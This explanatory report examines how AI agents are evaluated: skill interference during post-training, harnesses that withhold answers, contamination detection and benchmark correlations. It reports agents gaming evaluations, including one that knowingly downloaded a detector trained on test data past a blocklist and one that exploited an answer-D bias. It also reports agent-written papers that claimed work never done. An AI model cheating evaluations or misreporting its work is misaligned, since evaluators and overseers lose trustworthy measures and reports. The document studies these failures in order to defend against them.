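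| Distillation | 21.25 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 22.29 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Merging | 14.79 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Shared model with add-ons | 21.04 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

The model lost little of its mathematical ability when it learned to search, but the customer-service stage erased its gains in both mathematics and search. The last stage included no training on search, yet it raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5, so the customer-service stage can't have completely removed the search skill. It may have changed how the model responds to search questions more than what the model can do.

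The losses also have causes other than the order of the stages. The instruction specialist had no other training, yet it scored 0 on AIME26, where the base model scored 6.46. But training on one skill sometimes improved another. The search specialist scored 62.4 on IF-Eval, 16 points more than the base model.

### What each remedy gains and loses

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Wang and colleagues used the final sequential model as the student and the versions saved after each stage as its teachers. The student attempts a task, the teacher for that skill assigns probabilities to each word the student might write next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The standard method failed on search, where the student ended up producing no valid answers. That method penalises a student for choosing words to which the teacher gives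 a low probability, but not for dropping other words to which the teacher gives a substantial one. Adding a penalty for dropped words, applied only where the teacher was uncertain, fixed the problem.

The distilled model scored 21.25 on AIME26 and 45.2 on NQ, which closes about 70% of the gap between the sequential model and the specialists. Its customer service score fell by 1.9 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

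A second remedy is to collect the specialists' successful answers and fine-tune the sequential model on them. This recovered more of the search skill, but the instruction-following score fell from 84.8 to 53.6. The training data included over 225,000 instruction-following examples, so competition from the other skills may not fully explain that loss.

Merging needs no further training. It takes the change that each stage's version has made to the base model's weights and adds a share of each change back to the base:

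Merged weights = base + Σ λₖ × (version k − base)

With four equal shares, the merged model beat the sequential one at mathematics and search but lost more than half of its customer-service score. Changing the shares mostly shifted the losses between tasks. In a merge that also included the base model, giving the search version 60% of the weight raised the search score to 44.5 and cut customer service to 0.9. The merging results are less certain than the others because another table in *ACLArena* gives a search score of 10.3, instead of 39.0, for what appears to be the same equal merge.

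Wang and colleagues' own method keeps the skills partly separate by freezing a shared model and training a small set of extra weights for each skill. Software then chooses which set to use based on the tools and instructions given to the agent. The method nearly matched the specialists on everything except mathematics. AIME26 has only 30 problems, each tried 16 times, so the three remedies that scored 21 to 22 there are effectively tied. Only one set of weights is active at a time, and nobody has tested the method on a job that needs two skills at once, such as searching for a fact while serving a customer.

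### Training the skills together

*ACLArena* includes no model trained by reinforcement learning on all four skills at once, the obvious alternative to teaching them in turn. Its nearest equivalent, the base model fine-tuned on a mixture of all four specialists' answers, did well at mathematics and search but scored at most 10.1 in customer service. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests joint reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in five areas: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. After fine-tuning on 14 million mixed examples, the model went through reinforcement learning either in one area or in all five together.

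The jointly trained model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks. It scored 73.4 on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 70.4 for the mathematics specialist, and 60.7 on function calling, compared with 59.1 for the tool specialist. It scored about two points below the coding specialist on both coding tests. Joint training took 58% of the processor time needed to train five specialists and distil them into one model. Most of these differences are small and come from a single training run for each model, but they show no sign of losses like those in *ACLArena*.

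The shared fine-tuning may explain part of the contrast. The 4-billion-parameter model had seen every kind of task before reinforcement learning began, while Wang and colleagues introduced tool use midway through supervised fine-tuning on one narrow task at a time. They found that such fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning. This can't fully explain the contrast, though, because their search stage also included fine-tuning and did little harm to mathematics performance.

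Which skills are trained together also matters. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), training a model on games alongside mathematics or code made it substantially worse at both. But in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained specialists for conversation and text-based games, then distilled them into a single model that matched each specialist. Developers of larger systems still have to manage the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using an extra round of distillation to rebalance skills that had drifted up and down as the number of training environments grew.

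Wang and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for the interference in *ACLArena*. The changes reinforcement learning made at different stages pointed in almost unrelated directions, which they take as a sign that the tasks can conflict. But *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similarly unrelated directions among specialist models that were merged with no measurable loss compared with joint training. So unrelated directions alone are poor evidence of a conflict.

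### Agents build one general model

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task like PostTrainBench's, but required them to train a single model in six skills. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, worked as a team on Qwen3-4B-Base for 104 hours. They could use public data and samples from their own models, but could not call or download any other model. The total cost was about $11,800.

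The agents combined known methods. Supervised fine-tuning brought the best score among the final model's ancestors to 49.7, reinforcement learning to 61.7, and merging different agents' models to 65.5. Training on the models' own shortest correct answers and a final merge took it to 66.1. Merging worked better here than in *ACLArena*, perhaps because every agent had trained its models for all six skills, so the models conflicted less when merged.

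The agents still had to trade one skill against another. When one agent moved a merged model's weights 20% further from the base model, the model's logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0. Increasing that extra distance from 10% to 30% lowered its knowledge score from 66.8 to 63.8. The team trained no single-skill models for comparison, so we don't know how much better the model would have been at any one skill if it hadn't needed the other five.

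### A hidden twin for every visible test

While working, the agents could see their scores and every graded answer on six tests. Zhou and colleagues paired each test with a hidden one that measures the same skill with different material, and the agents didn't know the hidden tests existed. The environment also removed any training example that contained at least half of the 13-word sequences in a question from either set of tests.

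Zhou and colleagues compared the finished model's scores with those of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the same model that its maker post-trained. Each cell in the last two columns gives the visible score, then the hidden score.

| Skill | Visible test | Hidden twin | Agents' model | Qwen's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Contests from early 2025 | Contests from November 2025 on | 38.4 / 33.3 | 44.2 / 42.5 |
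| Logic | Half of ZebraLogic | The other half | 63.0 / 62.5 | 79.5 / 77.7 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench, 2024 | LiveCodeBench, 2025 | 51.1 / 37.9 | 45.1 / 33.6 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | 70.4 / 43.3 | 64.1 / 36.5 |
| Instructions | IFEval | IFBench | 85.2 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 30.3 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | Four types from ALFWorld | Two other types | 95.6 / 74.7 | 81.8 / 66.8 |
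| Average | | | 67.3 / 48.2 | 66.5 / 47.9 |

The agents' model scored 19.1 points lower on the hidden suite than on the visible tests, and Qwen's version scored 18.6 points lower. Most of the gap must therefore come from harder questions, not from the agents tuning their model to the visible tests. The comparison would miss some tuning if Qwen's developers had also aimed at the visible benchmarks, several of which are well known. The logic test doesn't have this problem because both halves come from the same set of puzzles, and the agents' model scored almost the same on each.

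Although the averages were equal, the agents' model was far better than Qwen's version at household tasks and far worse at logic. On the other five skills alone, it would trail Qwen's version by 1.8 points on the visible suite and 1.2 on the hidden one. Qwen's best reasoning version of the model was well ahead of both, scoring 80.5 on the visible suite and 63.0 on the hidden one.

### Four agents with the same idea

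Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of worked solutions, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main source of training data. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. They had not yet written any notes for each other, so the most likely reason they agreed is that they were copies of one model with the same prior knowledge.

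At hour 36, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on this collection and began training a new line of models on other data. That line stalled near 55 while the team's best model was near 62, and merging the two lowered the logic score. The agent dropped the new line after about ten hours. Nobody compared the data sources under equal conditions, so it is unclear whether the first choice was the best.

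From hour 21 onwards, every new best model combined work by several agents. The agents' four final submissions scored within two points of each other on each suite, but they shared much of the same training, so they are not four independent successes. The result comes from one trial with one team and one small base model.

### Scoring the skills that nobody targeted

*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model for one benchmark damages its other skills, using six agents and eight tasks involving images, sound, video and code. The starting model, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, had already been post-trained, so it had more skills to lose than the base models used in PostTrainBench. Each agent had three runs per task, with 24 hours and eight processors for each run.

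Liu and colleagues scored each submission on its target. For one run per task, they also scored the submission on two tests from other areas, which they had fixed in advance. A model trained on images, for example, answered questions about sound and about video with sound. The measure is the submitted model's score minus the starting model's score on the same questions.

On the targets, 25 of the 48 average results were worse than the starting model's. Of the 96 results on the extra tests, 53 were worse, 41 were better and two were unchanged. Many of the changes are too small to mean much on tests of this size, but nine were losses of more than five points. Six of the nine came from models trained by Claude Opus 4.8.

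The largest loss occurred when Gemini 3.8 Flash trained a model for JointAVBench, a test of video with sound. The trained model's score on that test rose from 59.9% to 71.3%, but its score on image questions fell by 29.9 points. The gain was also suspect. Liu and colleagues flagged the run because the model appeared to have learned to favour answer D, which is correct for 92% of JointAVBench questions.

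The same flaw makes JointAVBench a poor test of untargeted skills. All four gains of more than five points on the extra tests came from this benchmark, so they may reflect a growing preference for answer D rather than better understanding. An extra test reliably shows damage or benefit only if a model can't raise its score by such a shortcut.

Averaging over many extra tests can hide a large drop on one of them. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, took models that read images and text and trained them on one subject at a time. Scores on a test of counting objects fell by as much as 67% of their starting value, while averages over ten benchmarks stayed roughly flat because other scores improved. The losses were much smaller in models that handle only text. The researchers propose reporting the average change over the k benchmarks that did worst, for every k from one up to the full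 set. If one of ten scores falls by 60% and the others each rise by 5%, the overall average falls by only 1.5%, but the change is −60% for the worst benchmark and averages about −17% over the worst three.

### Damage in the weights and damage in the files

Giving an agent correct starting files removes a carried error, such as a wrong sales figure it copied into a spreadsheet, but doesn't remove interference between skills. A model that became worse at mathematics because of customer-service training will still be worse at it when its starting files are correct.

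Interference can't explain why a finished agent does worse in a workflow than on single tasks, because the same weights produce both scores and any damage from training already lowers the single-task score. Interference matters when the scores come from different versions of a model, as in PostTrainBench.

These experiments therefore resemble linked work only in a limited way. In both, success at each part separately doesn't guarantee success at the whole, and the size of the loss has to be measured. PostTrainBench could measure this loss by having the same agent train one model for all seven targets, testing that model on each target, and comparing each result with that of the agent's specialist for that target. The total training time would have to be the same in both conditions, because otherwise the general model would get ten hours and the seven specialists would get seventy.

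## How evaluation harnesses keep answers away from agents

PostTrainBench relied on a rule and a judge to keep agents from using the test questions. Other evaluation harnesses try to make the answers inaccessible by adding them late, scoring on hidden material, blocking web pages or using unpublished problems. Agents can still get around each of these methods. Feedback is especially hard to control, because an agent that sees its score often enough can fit its work to a test without seeing the answers. Linked tasks add to the problem because an agent can carry what it learns from one task to the next.

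### Adding the tests after the agent has finished

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own agent scaffold (the "harness" in the title) and measured the results on ten benchmarks. The testing software added reference answers and grading tests to an agent's environment only after the agent had stopped working on the task.

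This prevents the accidental leaks that Harbor's newer task format also guards against, because an agent can't read a file that isn't there yet. It doesn't stop an agent from finding a published solution online, so Xu ended every task description by forbidding the use of published solutions, the developers' own fixes and evaluation files. After the runs, a script scanned all the logs for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked each log it flagged. Any confirmed cheating would have scored zero, but the checks confirmed none.

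That result depends on the script, because the agents checked only the logs it had flagged. Having people read a random sample of the other logs would show how much the script misses.

Tests added after the agent finishes may also run in an environment the agent has changed. If the agent has altered a program the tests rely on, the score can be wrong even if the agent did not intend to cheat. SWE-Milestone avoids most of this problem by copying the agent's code into a separate container for scoring.

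### A visible score and a hidden one

An agent trying to improve its work needs feedback on whether its last change helped, so the harness can't withhold every score. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, agents have 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. They have no internet access and can submit any number of times. The harness grades a copy of each submission in a fresh container and returns a validation score. If that score is the best so far, the harness also runs the submission on a sealed test, but never shows the agent the result.

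Only the hidden results count for the ranking. The measure is an average over time,

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T

where rᵢ is the hidden-test reward of the submission that currently leads on validation, Δtᵢ is how long it stays in the lead, and T is the total time. (AUARC stands for "area under the autoresearch curve".) An agent that holds a reward of 0.3 for the first 6 hours and 0.5 for the other 18 gets (0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 18)/24, or 0.45. An early improvement therefore counts for more than a late one.

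To see how well the agents' gains carry over to the hidden test, Bespoke Labs computes the same average from the validation scores and divides the difference between the two averages by the larger one. If the validation average is 0.50 and the hidden one is 0.45, the gap is 10%. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a new best validation score with a version that did worse on the hidden test than an earlier one. The agent couldn't have known this because it saw only the validation score.

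A gap between the validation and hidden-test averages doesn't prove overfitting, as Bespoke Labs points out, because the hidden test may be harder. In *Athanor*, the hidden tests were harder than their visible counterparts, which explained most of the gap in scores. Running both tests on solutions that weren't tuned to the validation set would show how much harder the hidden test is.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) examined research loops in which an agent repeatedly edits code and measures the result. On four tasks, only 38% to 49% of the gain measured inside the loop appeared on held-out evaluation. Hidden scoring keeps the rest of that gain out of the published result, but it doesn't help the agent choose a better version, because the agent still chooses by the visible score.

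### Blocking web pages and checking the logs

The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) need the internet. Each gets a file of 2.6 to 5.6 million unlabelled items, such as documents that either a person or a language model wrote, and has ten hours to label them all cheaply. The agent may download software and models, but the datasets and their labels are public. The harness therefore sends all web traffic through a proxy that logs it and blocks pages hosting the datasets or models trained on their labels.

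A blocklist covers only the sources its writers thought of, so a judge model also audited all 60 runs (ten models, three tasks, two runs each). It had access to the agent's files, its full record of actions, the web log and the correct labels. It passed 59 runs and found one contaminated. In that run, the agent had knowingly downloaded a detector of AI-written text trained partly on the test dataset. The download came from a site missing from the blocklist. Sonthalia and colleagues updated the list, repeated the run and used the new result.

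Checking for suspiciously high scores would not have caught the contamination, because the contaminated run scored 0.857 and one of Claude Opus 5's clean runs scored 0.925. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The 59 clean verdicts may include runs in which the agent reached the labels, because the judge's instructions count a run as clean if the agent tried to get them and failed, or got them but certainly didn't use them. The judge also ran on GLM 5.3 Flash, the same model as the agent it caught. That agent had described the download in its closing summary, which made the violation easy to find. As with PostTrainBench's judge, planting less obvious violations would show how often the audit misses them.

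Blocking is harder when the task itself is to search the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the agent Tongyi DeepResearch as it answered medical questions from six public benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, its searches found pages with both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Students share such questions on forums and revision sites, so a filter that blocks only dataset repositories misses many of the leaks. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set, Google's Gemini Deep Research also visited a page that contained the question and its answer.

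It is less clear how much this raises overall scores. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). But those 77 may be harder than the rest, and on two of the other benchmarks the same comparison gives the opposite result. A better test would run the agent on the same questions with and without a filter blocking such pages.

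*Glasseek* (2026) describes a filter that removes benchmark names and known sources of leaks from both the agent's queries and the search results. Rules like these miss a copied question on a page that doesn't name the benchmark. They can also block too much, including the article a question's author worked from, which gives away much of the answer but is also what a good researcher would look for.

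### New and private questions

If an answer has never been published, an agent can't find it online or have learned it in training. According to Liang, Yu and colleagues, test designers usually ensure this by keeping test cases permanently secret or repeatedly building new ones. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) used unpublished research ideas. Scientists at US national laboratories each suggested a way to follow up one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Agents then had to do the research and write the paper. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

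The main drawback is the experts' time this takes. Each task uses up an idea that a scientist could have pursued, and the same scientist has to work out how to judge the result. That limits the benchmark to 15 tasks, too few for precise scores. An agent that fails all 15 could still have a true success rate of up to about 18%. The tasks are also public now, so later models may train on them.

A permanently secret test stays useful longer but is harder for outsiders to check. The grading faults that a researcher found in CORE-Bench could have gone unnoticed for years had the test been secret.

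New questions also don't protect against false reporting. In Welleck's study, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

### How scores give away hidden answers

Suppose an agent trains 100 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%. On a test of 500 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring version will score about 55.6%. On new questions, it should score about 50%, like the others.

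With 5,000 questions, the lucky gain from the same 100 versions would be only 1.8 points. It is also smaller if the versions tend to get the same questions right, as versions of one model usually do.

Besides picking the luckiest version, an agent can use each score to decide what to try next. If it changes one answer and the score rises by one question, it has learned the correct answer without seeing it. Most agents don't work this way, but any change they keep because the score rose may have helped only on those questions.

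Two remedies from 2015 limit what each score reveals. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a filter between the analyst and the held-out data. The filter compares a model's score on the analyst's own training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget.

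Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards. It gives participants a new, rounded score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, so they can't see small gains that came from luck. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 62, the leaderboard would show 62 for submissions that score 61.2 and 62.8, and 63 for one that scores 63.3.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried a stricter version with research agents. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. The less the feedback can vary, the less the final model can depend on the validation data. If there are N possible sequences of feedback, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score differs from the true score by at most

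ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of validation items. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. That leaves about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, and with 5,000 validation items the seventh model's score is within 4.7 points of the truth. If the agent saw its exact score each time, the number of possible sequences would be so large that the same formula would guarantee only about 21 points. With 500 items instead of 5,000, even the yes-or-no feedback would guarantee only about 15 points, so it offers little formal protection on a benchmark of that size.

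In practice, the agents overfitted much less than these limits allow. Bertran and colleagues ran Claude agents on eight datasets, and agents given yes-or-no feedback did as well on hidden data as agents given exact scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, validation and hidden scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Less detailed feedback does not seem to have hurt the agents' performance, which is a good reason to try it in other harnesses.

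The researchers explain this by arguing that good strategies are short. They had a second agent try to reproduce the first one's result from the training data and a description no longer than 32 tokens. The second agent came within 5% of the first one's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the search. A description that short has little room for details of individual validation items. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents did overfit, and a second agent working from a short description could not reproduce those gains.

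This result conflicts with *Beneath the Diff* less than it may seem to. A two-point gap is small in absolute terms, but it is half of a four-point gain. Bertran and colleagues' classification datasets also had at least 5,000 validation items each, while many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so chance affects their scores more.

### Finding contamination before and after training

None of these safeguards helps if the model already learned the answers in training. Developers can check their data for test questions before training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of the company's post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. The search found copies of a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test. Some of the copies were in Chinese and shared almost no word sequences with the originals.

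The search compares wording and meaning, and a judge model then examines the closest pairs. To test it, NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in known ways and counted how many it caught:

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the ending kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
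| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words removed | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The search misses some real copies, because the judge checks only pairs that the lower-compute comparisons picked out. It also checks only for the problem statement, so it can't find a leaked answer that appears without its question.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the finished model. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten methods for doing this. They fine-tuned models on half the questions of six benchmarks and checked whether each method could tell that half from the other. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a question from the training half above one from the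 other half, so guessing scores 50%.

Immediately after fine-tuning a model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best detection method averaged 89%, and several simpler ones averaged about 73%. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean data, the signals that most of the methods rely on were weaker, and they kept weakening as this training continued. The benefit of contamination lasted longer. After the reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never trained on the test questions.

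When contamination was the last step in training a model that could already reason well, nearly all the detection methods did about as well as guessing. Most look for questions on which the model is unusually confident. Wang and colleagues found that the contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not been trained on, so the seen and unseen questions no longer looked different.

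Another common check compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on a new wording. A model that had only memorised the text should do worse on the new wording. *CleanScore* (2026) tested this by training a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on questions from a science test. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 points on the new wording, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leak.

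Larger models may leave different traces, but failing to detect a leak with any of these methods is weak evidence that a model never saw the test. It is safer to prevent leaks or to use questions written after the model's training ended.

### When each item can be released

When tasks are isolated, a reset removes most of what an agent could carry into its next attempt. In a workflow, the agent has to keep its files and often its memory, so the harness must control when each answer, file and score becomes available. Froger and colleagues' pilot with the misconfigured container showed how quickly one leak can spread through a session.

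Even the experiments that measure carried errors can create leaks. If a tester replaces a faulty spreadsheet with a correct one before the agent writes the memo, the agent receives the answer to the previous task. The harness therefore has to work in a fixed order:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's spreadsheet and accepts no further versions for scoring.
2. It scores the copy in a separate container and withholds the result.
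3. It puts the correct spreadsheet in the agent's folder and releases the memo task.
4. When the workflow ends, it deletes the agent's files and notes before the next attempt begins.

SWE-Milestone's isolated condition reveals answers in the same way, because the correct starting code for a later milestone includes the developers' solutions to the milestones it builds on. An agent that kept its memory between tasks and did the isolated tasks first would have seen many of the answers before it began the sequence. The two conditions therefore need separate copies of the agent that share no memory.

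Limiting the size of an agent's memory gives little protection against leaked answers. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in earlier research runs into a single sentence and gave it to agents starting a new, shorter run. Opus 5's average reward on the hidden tests rose from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the way to the 0.592 it reached with the full research process. The sentence contained real knowledge rather than leaked answers, but a note that short could just as easily give the location of an answer. *Glasseek* lists previous agents' solution traces among the sources where agents found benchmark answers.

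Harnesses also need to apply the same control to the agent's access to scores. An agent that can see its score five times on each task in a 20-task workflow gets 100 scores. If the tasks share test material, luck and leaked information can build up over all 100. Many of SWE-Milestone's tests for existing functions probably apply at several milestones, so an agent would also learn something about the next milestone from its score on the current one.

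Clients comment on work, so withholding all feedback would make a workflow less realistic. In *DeliverBench*, the correction to the 2026 payment was part of the job, and an agent needed it to deliver the right figures. A sensible rule is to release what a real client would know and say at each stage, and to withhold the scoring criteria and results until the end.

In Xu's experiment, the model read the full records of its previous tasks, including the scores and the graders' explanations, before rewriting its scaffold. The scaffold could therefore store answers. Xu used each training task only once in the main stage and measured progress on separate tasks that the model never saw while rewriting. In early trials with no limit on new code, the scaffold had filled up with rules that worked only for particular tasks, so Xu also capped the number of lines the model could add in each round. For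 GPT-5.6 Sol, the final scaffold scored about five points higher than the original on the unseen tasks, a gain that memorised answers to the training tasks could not explain.

A tester can also control what an agent sees by restoring a real project to an earlier state. *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) builds 75 tasks from the projects of researchers who had been working with agents. Each task restores the researcher's workspace as it was when they made a particular request, including unfinished files, old versions and failed attempts. The workspace doesn't yet contain the files that the researcher's agent produced in response, so they can't give the answer away.

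Starting with a clean folder would be safer still, but it would remove much of the difficulty. Three models passed about 69% of the tasks when Huang checked only the requested output and general standards, but between 28.4% and 40.0% when the checks also covered earlier decisions and the state of the workspace. However, the earlier work in a frozen project always comes from someone else's session, so the test can't measure how an agent copes with its own mistakes.

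## Whether single-task rankings carry over to workflows

Companies choosing an agent for linked tasks often have only single-task scores to go by. These scores separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which of several strong models will do best. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on blockchain transactions. The rank correlation between their results on single actions and on workflows was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the ten models that did best on single actions, the correlation was only 0.49.

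### The case for single-task scores

Single tasks are cheap to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500 repairs. Linked tasks take far longer. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) chains 574 programming steps into 69 projects and allows the agent two to four hours per step, or about 1,300 hours for one pass through the benchmark.

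Single tasks are also easier to repeat, because a tester can rerun one without redoing the others, and easier to interpret, because a failure can't come from an error in an earlier task.

It may sometimes be possible to predict agent scores without running agent tasks. Song and colleagues took questions from 19 benchmarks that a model answers without acting as an agent, such as tests of mathematics and short programming problems. They picked the questions that best tracked models' scores on an agent benchmark, or that best captured broad differences between models, and fitted a formula to predict agent scores from the answers. To test the method, they predicted the score of each of 14 models using a formula fitted to the other 13. With 100 questions, the predictions for four agent benchmarks were off by less than four percentage points on average, and they identified the better of two models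 about 85% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost. But all four benchmarks consist of single tasks, so the result doesn't show that cheap questions can predict performance on workflows.

### How closely benchmarks agree

The strongest argument for single-task scores is that a better model usually does better at almost everything. Statisticians call this a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models on many tests. Epoch AI relies on it for its Capabilities Index, which puts 264 models on one scale using 59 benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

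The pattern also holds when the benchmarks include agent tasks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of which test professional work or multi-step tool use. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Zhu also predicted scores on each of those four benchmarks from a model's average score on the other eleven, and the predictions explained 77% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two analyses are not independent, because both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

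These figures are probably too high for someone choosing between current models. Newer models beat older ones on nearly every test, so comparing models from several years produces high correlations almost automatically. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are compatible with no drop.

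Some evidence also suggests that agent work is partly a separate skill. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general factor captured about half of the variation in scores. Models ranked high on a second, much weaker factor if they were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest-ranked were all Claude models. Epoch AI takes this as a hint that developers have to work on each ability separately, and that scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. If so, single-task scores would predict workflow performance only as long as developers keep improving both single-task and workflow skills.

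*APTBench* (2025) found weak, mostly negative correlations between older general tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that recent models all score near the top of the older tests, so the small differences between them mean little. A single-task benchmark can predict other results only if it is hard enough to separate the models.

### Twenty models on single actions and workflows

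*EVM-QuestBench* tests both kinds of task. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that runs programs on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A model is asked, for example, to exchange 0.1 units of one currency for another, and writes a short program to create the transaction. The benchmark runs the program on a private copy of a real blockchain and checks the resulting balances.

Of the 107 tasks, 62 require a single action and 45 are workflows that need two to six steps, most often three. In one workflow, the model has to exchange one currency for another, deposit both in a shared pool, and then lock up the tokens it receives as a receipt for the deposit. If it locks up the wrong tokens, it scores zero even though the first two steps worked. The model earns up to 100 points for a workflow if the final state is right, and loses points for taking more rounds than necessary. Yang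 and colleagues ran each task five times with new amounts and published the averages.

To compare the two rankings, take the difference d between each model's two ranks and square it:

| Model | Single actions (max. 6,200) | Rank | Workflows (max. 4,500) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 4,302 | 1 | 3,561 | 7 | 36 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 4,278 | 2 | 3,958 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 4,128 | 3 | 3,646 | 3 | 0 |
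| GPT-5.1 | 3,715 | 4 | 3,617 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3,609 | 5 | 2,116 | 13 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 3,605 | 6 | 3,633 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,458 | 7 | 3,468 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3,265 | 8 | 3,768 | 2 | 36 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3,221 | 9 | 2,367 | 12 | 9 |
| Mimo-V2-Flash | 3,189 | 10 | 1,723 | 16 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,071 | 11 | 3,638 | 4 | 49 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 2,980 | 12 | 3,207 | 9 | 9 |
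| Devstral-2512 | 2,892 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 36 |
| GLM-4.6 | 2,881 | 14 | 1,971 | 15 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2,775 | 15 | 2,883 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1-Mini | 2,510 | 16 | 3,190 | 10 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1,801 | 17 | 160 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,554 | 18 | 2,011 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 223 | 19 | 38 | 18 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 140 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The squares add up to 352. For n models, the rank correlation is

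ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 352) / (20 × 399) = 0.74

With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

A correlation of this size is useful. Of the 190 pairs of models, 147 (77%) are in the same order on single actions and workflows. A buyer who picked Gemini-3-Pro for its top score on single actions would have got a model that averaged 79 points out of 100 on workflows. The best model on workflows, Claude-Sonnet-4.5, averaged 88, and the average across all 20 models was 54.

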